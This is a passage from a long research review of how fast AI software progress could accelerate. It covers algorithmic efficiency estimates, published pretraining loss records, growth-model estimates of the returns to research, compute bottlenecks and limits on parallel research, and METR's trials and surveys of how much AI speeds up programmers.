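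Next they trained both Transformers and LSTMs, the older architecture that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating the curves to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold gain from LSTMs to early Transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed 3.7-fold, and everything else contributed 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Measured in doublings, 88% of the total comes from the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose value grows with scale.

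The estimates so far compare as follows. The doubling times follow from the yearly growth or the other way round.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best guess including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 months (2.1 to 12) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6.3-fold | 4.5 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 8 months (5 to 14) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with growing compute | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
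| Patel and Han, fixed at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3-fold | 31 months |

The last row uses their estimate that someone who kept to a very small budget would have gained perhaps 20-fold over the whole period. That is less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law (the regular improvement of computer chips) would bring in ten years.

This matters for arguments about a software-driven intelligence explosion, which assume that AI researchers keep improving the software while compute stays roughly fixed. A company with a large, fixed budget would get the full benefit of a new architecture, perhaps several hundredfold, but only once. Historically, budgets grew about fourfold a year, so the measured gain from the Transformer kept growing long after its invention. Anyone who assumes that training efficiency would keep doubling every 4.5 months at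 fixed compute is therefore assuming that AI researchers would find new methods fast enough to replace the gains that came from growing budgets. Finding them could be hard without more compute, because an improvement whose benefit grows with compute may look unimpressive in a small experiment.

The estimated rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model at a time. These models' efficiency advantage grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about twofold against ordinary Transformers.

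This result is uncertain for three reasons. The largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation, over about five orders of magnitude, heroic. The total also depends strongly on how fast LSTMs improve with size, which few people have studied. Finally, Epoch AI points to a year in which models improved without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains can't easily explain that improvement, but better data could. This uncertainty also affects estimates of the returns to research (r), because they use a rate of software progress as an input.

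### The price of running a model

Some takeoff arguments cite a much faster trend, the fall in the price of using AI models. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (March 2025) that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These figures measure what customers pay to use a finished model, not the compute needed to train one. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins.

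One of these quantities can improve while the other worsens. According to Patel and Han, companies train some models on up to 100 times as much data as would be efficient for training, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. This lowers the price of use but makes training less efficient. Reasoning models have the opposite effect. They cost much more to run, but Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to them was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

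A falling price matters for takeoff because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run at once. But the price drop applies to a fixed level of ability. If a model good enough to replace an expert is new and expensive, a 900-fold drop in the price of last year's abilities doesn't make it affordable.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) gave outsiders a rare look at a company's own measurements by publishing the loss of OpenAI's models, under the name log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, and is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. Pachocki proposed that companies use this figure to set shared safety standards.

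*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR's other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*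 (2026).

The ratio is high partly because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the loss had fallen by 0.05 a year in that time, the recent decline would be about three times as fast as the earlier one instead of seven times.

Loss typically falls towards a floor, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss also does not mean that software improves seven times as fast. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, ten times the compute removed about 19% of the loss above the floor. If OpenAI's models followed the same curve, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 7 times as much effective compute with a floor of zero, but about 130 times with a floor of 0.5. Nobody outside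 OpenAI can tell which is closer, because the curve and floor for this sample of code are not public.

### Possible causes of the faster decline

Even a precise figure for effective compute would not show how much of it came from software. OpenAI could have used more compute, better algorithms, better data or all three, and the record of losses would look the same in each case. The record also can't show whether AI or human researchers made the improvements.

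Timing could also explain the fast decline. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. By gw's account, two years of ordinary human research then took effect at once, and larger training runs followed in quick succession. If so, the fast decline should end once the backlog runs out, whereas it should continue if AI is speeding up the research. The data cover less than a year after the break and fit either explanation. Pachocki's post suggests that a sudden surge of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, but the loss record alone can't confirm that forecast.

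Anthropic's data support gw's account only in part. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss record on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up, but a backlog at OpenAI can't explain Anthropic's apparent speedup. The two companies test on different text, so their losses are not directly comparable.

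The measurements may also contain errors. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says the chart dates models by release or evaluation, which can come long after training. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are. The change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have hidden some earlier progress and so inflated the ratio. (Magic avoids the problem by measuring loss per byte of text.) Mowshowitz also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small.

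Finally, loss is an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In 2026, the loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in its trend at that time, according to Techkoll. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes.

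## Historical estimates of the returns to research

If AI systems did all AI research, companies could run far more of them than they now employ human researchers, so progress would probably speed up at first. Whether it kept accelerating would depend on two opposing effects. Better software would give a company more or better AI researchers, but each discovery would leave harder ones for later. The returns to research (r) measure the strength of the first effect relative to the second. In the simplest model, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1, and changing one assumption can move most of them to the other side.

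### The growth model

Nearly all the estimates use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe growth in the whole economy. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

*A* is software quality, usually training efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time. *E* is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The exponent λ shows how strongly progress responds to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β shows how much harder discoveries become as software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

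(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β

Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and doubling software quality divides it by 2^β. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The rate rises only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if r = λ/β is above 1.

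Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes one paper a month. The discoveries in its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If doublings kept shortening at this rate, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. That is impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

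Researchers can estimate r without waiting for automation. When software improves at a steady rate, the growth in effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software quality. Rearranged, this gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

If software quality doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5.

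The derivation assumes that effort grows in proportion to *A*, which is true if *A* measures how efficiently a company can run its models. Most estimates for AI instead use training efficiency, which brings more capable models rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues note that the derivation then also needs the questionable assumption that a model with twice the effective training compute is worth twice as many researchers.

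### The whole economy and computer chips

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development need more and more research to keep progressing at the same rate. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, they found an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. Epoch AI's replication gave about 0.25. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4 and lowers β from 3.1 to 2.4, which gives an r of 0.31.

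It doesn't follow that an intelligence explosion is impossible because ideas get harder to find. A given effort buys less and less growth whenever β is above zero, whereas acceleration under full automation requires only that β be smaller than λ. Computer hardware is a good example. It is one of the fields in which research has become less productive, yet Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that r has been about 7 for hardware historically and about 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022. Each time cumulative research spending doubled, the cost of computing halved five to seven times. (Forethought adds that these figures may be somewhat too high.)

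### Chess engines and other software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies software because chips and national economies are poor stand-ins for AI research. In 2025, Shah and colleagues called it the most detailed study of its kind, but did not consider its evidence conclusive.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value has roughly a one-in-eight chance of being above 1.

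For each of four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for quality, and it measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field. It combined these data with a deliberately vague prior. Forethought lists the central estimates as 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. All four are above 1, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because its data are much better.

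Later users have not always kept that order of priority. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes returns of about 1.25 from this study as an input, but allows for wide uncertainty. A reader who sees only the 1.25 wouldn't know that the study's estimate for the best-measured field was below 1.

### Three fields of AI

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models. They took rates of software progress from earlier studies and measured effort by the number of papers in each field.

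| Field | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727 to 2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.380 to 2.708 |
| Language models | 1.069 to 3.212 |

Chan and colleagues print these intervals without naming the fields. The last one must belong to language models, because Ho and Whitfill write that the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and only this one does. The other two are matched to fields in the order Ho and Whitfill list them. That order also fits the earlier estimate for computer vision. Its range of 0.8 to 2.4 is about as wide, relative to its size, as the interval in the first row, and much narrower than the one in the second.

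The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Chan and colleagues use them to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

That figure is less certain than r. With only one growth rate for quality and one for effort, the data determine the ratio of λ to β but barely constrain either exponent. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but a tenfold increase would take about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 also implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than the two exponents.

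Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software quality doubles in the first month after full automation. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### How the proxies bias the result

Overestimating the growth of research effort makes the estimate of r too low, and underestimating it makes the estimate too high.

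Counts of language-model papers miss ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, a design feature of the Transformer that owes much to computer vision. This omission could bias the estimate either way, depending on whether those fields grew faster or slower than language research. Counting papers from more fields wouldn't easily fix this, because many of them would have nothing to do with language models. Paper counts also leave out the compute used for experiments. That compute probably grew faster than the number of papers, so leaving it out would make the estimated r too high. (Chan and colleagues describe the proxy as the number of authors, but Ho and Whitfill counted papers.)

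Most measures of software quality cover only pretraining and omit gains from post-training or better use of tools, which makes estimates of r too low. But all the data come from years when compute grew rapidly. If some of the measured software progress required that growth, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, r would be lower with fixed compute.

Forethought tried to use judgement to account for such effects. It suggested that post-training and similar gains could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly do the same again. Its best guess was therefore an r of about 1 to 4, which it lowered to 0.5 to 2 for a world in which hardware stays constant. These adjustments are as large as the differences between the estimates it started from, so the final range depends at least as much on judgement as on data.

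### An estimate from company data

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's compute and staff from 2022 to 2025, rather than paper counts, to measure effort. They report that software improved at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, which means by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3. OpenAI's compute grew at a rate of 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold).

To combine compute and staff, they weight each by its share of research spending. In a competitive market that share should equal the percentage by which research effort rises when the input rises by 1%. They put compute's share between 0.59 and 0.75 and use the average, 0.67:

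growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The exact share hardly affects r, which is 0.99 at one end of the share's range and 0.93 at the other. But this method ignores academic research, which OpenAI also uses. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute grew more slowly in academia than at companies, so including academic research would raise r, quite possibly above 1.

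The rate of software progress matters much more. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of that rate and keeps the growth of effort at 1.15. These estimates cover different years, so the results only show how sensitive r is to the rate of software progress. The last column gives a third of r, the relevant number if compute stops growing.

| Software progress per year | r | A third of r |
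|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 3-fold (used by Ho and Whitfill) | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6.3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 1.60 | 0.53 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI, best guess) | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI, upper end) | 3.40 | 1.13 |

### If compute stays fixed

All these estimates come from a period when the number of researchers and the amount of compute both grew. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, only the number of AI researchers would grow quickly. Whether that would be enough depends on how well extra research labour can make up for a lack of compute for experiments.

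A common starting point is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which effort is compute to the power of 0.67 times labour to the power of 0.33. More labour always helps, but doubling it alone raises effort by only about 26%. Effort then grows as software quality to the power of 0.33, so the condition for acceleration becomes 0.33 × λ/β > 1. Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their estimates of r should fall to a third of their original values, which puts every central estimate below 1. Of the three intervals, only the one for language models still includes 1, with an upper end of 1.07.

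This affects the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate. They acknowledge in a note that r is lower when only labour grows, and they say that their model ignores compute bottlenecks for simplicity, but they still use the full r values of 1.2 to 1.9. If λ fell to a third of 1.40 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would slow down, with each doubling taking about 46% longer than the last.

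Cobb-Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the conclusion depends on this number. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that discoveries get easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

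### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so if the two are good substitutes, the companies should have greatly increased compute per employee.

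This gave an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour could easily replace compute. Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. In that case, the relevant input is the number of such experiments a company can afford, and the price of each has risen faster than wages because training runs have grown so much. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, depending on whether research requires experiments of that size.

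Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the version with large experiments, because a constant ratio means that the number of such experiments never changes in the data, so they can't estimate the effect of changing it.

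The elasticity estimate from the version with ordinary compute also changes with the data and method. It was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when Whitfill and Wu used data from 2020 onwards, and 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices another way. They nevertheless write that all their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results.

### Forethought's replies on compute

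Forethought argues that AI researchers could make progress despite a shortage of compute. More efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also find errors before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or concentrate on methods that need little compute.

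Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the evidence that critics at Epoch AI had drawn from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the elasticity between labour and compute, σ, is below 1 and compute is fixed, there is a limit to how much faster progress can get, even with unlimited labour. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, the limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's pace.

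| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum pace with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could do so much to improve experiments. He therefore expects the elasticity to be between 0.83 and 1. On this view, compute would hardly slow the early part of an intelligence explosion but might stop it later. Davidson also doubts that manufacturing is a good guide. The studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could increase research labour many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones.

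The objection to using manufacturing data is convincing, but it leaves the elasticity for AI research unknown and doesn't show that it is high. Davidson bases the range on a judgement about the maximum pace, and admits that a sceptic can reject it. The maximum also depends on the starting assumption that labour and compute matter equally. With Ho and Whitfill's compute share of two-thirds, an elasticity of 0.83 would allow a pace of less than 8 times today's, not 32 times.

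The main disagreement is about how large the experiments need to be. If small ones suffice, better software increases both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, and there is no reason to cut r to a third. If experiments must keep up with the largest training runs, better software doesn't increase their number, because companies use the same efficiency gains to make those runs more ambitious.

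Davidson's main evidence that small experiments can sustain software progress is historical. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer experiments near the largest size than it could ten years ago, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is a strong point, but leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's AI chips, so the number of such experiments each can run may have fallen much less. Forethought itself also raises a problem that small experiments wouldn't solve. In the past, each increase in compute opened up methods that nobody had tried at that size, and some were easy to find. If hardware stopped growing, no more methods would open up this way, and the difficulty of making discoveries might rise faster than it did in the historical data.

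Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could increase at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

### Limits on parallel research

Even with plenty of compute, a million researchers can't do a year's work in a few seconds. The growth model accounts for duplicated work through λ, but it sets no limit on speed, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any period, however short. This omission did little harm when economists applied the model to research that grew by a few percent a year, but it matters if the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold.

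Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds to the model a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Some steps of a training run or research project must wait for earlier ones, and researchers need ways to divide the work, share results and avoid repeating each other. Trammell calls these methods parallelization technology, and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. This technology determines the limit at any given time.

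In Trammell's model, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out. If parallelization technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, an r above 1 leads to an explosion as before. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion takes longer. If it is slower still, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration. Trammell thinks parallelization technology kept up well enough in the past that the number of researchers was usually the tighter limit, which is why historical data provide so little evidence about the effects of parallelization.

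AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share records instantly. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell proposes to measure how much adding agents helps by giving larger and larger groups of them the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

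### Measuring the whole loop

The standard model also simplifies the link from better software to more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three parts and multiplies them. The first is r, the second is how much research effort rises when AI capabilities improve, and the third is how much capabilities improve when training becomes more efficient. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is above 1. The standard model assumes that research effort is proportional to software quality, which sets the product of the second and third parts to 1. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends only on r.

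They calculate that each additional point on the ECI, which they use to measure capabilities, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which falls short, though they see signs that the loop is getting stronger. The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty in both numbers. A note on the paper by two of its authors (METR 2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and names the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

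Cunningham and colleagues also list the data that companies would need to release. Public headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and there are no figures for the compute that companies use to run AI systems for research. This compute is part of research effort, so if it grows quickly and analysts leave it out, their estimates of r will be too high.

### Experiments that could settle the matter

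Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the historical data would add little, and propose experiments instead. One would measure how much software progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms, as Patel and Han have since done at small scale. A large role for data could make an explosion less likely, though Ho and Whitfill note that AI systems might become good at producing and filtering data.

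To test the compute objection, they suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many improvements each group finds. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the company data, which is that the number of researchers, their pay and their compute all changed together. If groups with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, fixed hardware would be a much weaker obstacle than the Cobb-Douglas calculation implies. A further experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in larger ones, and so whether the improvements found with small budgets are useful.

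The last of these is the hardest to carry out. Showing that a method works at the largest scale takes about as much compute as a leading company's biggest training run, so only a few companies could do it. Ho and Whitfill therefore doubt that experiments will fully resolve the question.

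## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up work

Until AI does all AI research, it speeds up progress mainly by helping the people who do it. The size of that help, called researcher uplift, is therefore an input to most arguments about the early stages of takeoff. Analysts can estimate it by running experiments, surveying people, or counting what people produce. Published results for 2025 and 2026 range from a 19% slowdown to a fourfold gain. Most of these results are about programmers, whose work leaves detailed records.

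### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

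Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. When allowed to use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid all the programmers $150 an hour. Because they described the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't appear to speed up their work merely by producing more code or splitting one job into several.

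Across 246 tasks, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The programmers worked at 0.84 times their speed without AI but thought they had worked at 1.25 times, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

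The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Because the lower end is close to no effect, the trial is better evidence that AI did not save these people a fifth of their time than that it slowed them down by a fifth.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The models were unreliable (programmers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions) and lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Becker and colleagues warn that people who start a small project or work on unfamiliar code could still gain a lot. Much research code is new and short-lived, so the trial is a poor guide to AI research. The tools have also improved since the trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour,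 compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later.

### When programmers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks in total. It published the results in February (METR 2026). The last column of the table converts changes in time into speeds.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Speed with AI |
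|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 times (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 times (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 times (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

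Suppose a programmer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and doesn't help with the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer withholds half of the tasks that AI helps with from the study, the measured saving falls to 17%. If the programmer withholds all of them, it falls to zero.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One participant finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and did something else while they waited, which made it unclear how long each task had taken.

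Reanalysis can only partly correct such data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for missing tasks and programmers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high speed-ups, and estimates an overall speed-up of about 20%. This suggests that correcting for moderate selection would not raise METR's estimate to a doubling of speed. But no adjustment can recover information about tasks that nobody submitted, which may have had the largest gains.

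METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable", and METR is considering several replacements. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent people from withholding tasks, but would make the work less realistic. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI for the whole trial would also solve that problem, but would make it harder to recruit people and detect effects. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

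Trials that compare work done with and without AI get more expensive as AI improves, because someone still has to do the work without it. If a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, the comparison group must be paid for ten times as many hours per task. The large speed-ups that matter most to takeoff are therefore becoming the hardest to measure by experiment, and estimates of them will depend more on surveys and company records.

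### How the question changes the answer

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed from AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of respondents' work: how long they would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians for these three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

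The speedup from AI differs from the gain in value because AI changes what people choose to do. In an example from METR, someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speedup measured by time saved is 3.9 times. But nobody would have spent three weeks on that website. If it is worth as much as 8 hours of ordinary work, the value of the week's output is only 1.1 times what it would have been. The gain on tasks the person would have done anyway is zero.

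Kwa gives examples of such low-value work at METR, including redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. An answer based on the tasks people now do with AI therefore probably overstates the gain in value.

The most quoted self-report comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the website. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think of the tasks they do now. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than the poll result.

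Redwood Research points out that "four times as productive" can mean several things. It could mean that AI helps as much as making every employee four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, or as much as having four times as many employees, which would help much less because people have to coordinate. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

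The post's best guess in April for the first of these was only about 1.55, with low confidence. If the figure were really 4, the post's author would expect AI that can automate coding in 1.3 years rather than about four. The forecast could therefore shift by almost three years depending on how a single survey question is interpreted.

Different wording also makes it risky to combine surveys into a trend. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a productivity gain of 50%, or a factor of 1.5, in late 2025. The increase from 1.5 to 4 within a few months may partly reflect better models, but different people answered, and the question may also have been different.

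### How far to trust self-reports

METR asked its respondents one of the value questions for three dates. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 figure matches what the programmers in METR's trial had expected (a 24% cut in time, or about 1.3 times the speed), but METR measured a slowdown in that trial. The survey respondents did different work, so some of them may really have gained. Still, the match suggests that the survey captures beliefs about AI that were wrong in the one case where METR could check them.

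METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff answer more accurately because they know about the trial, but they could also have overcorrected, or do work that benefits less from AI.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine the resulting work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. A third probably did have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

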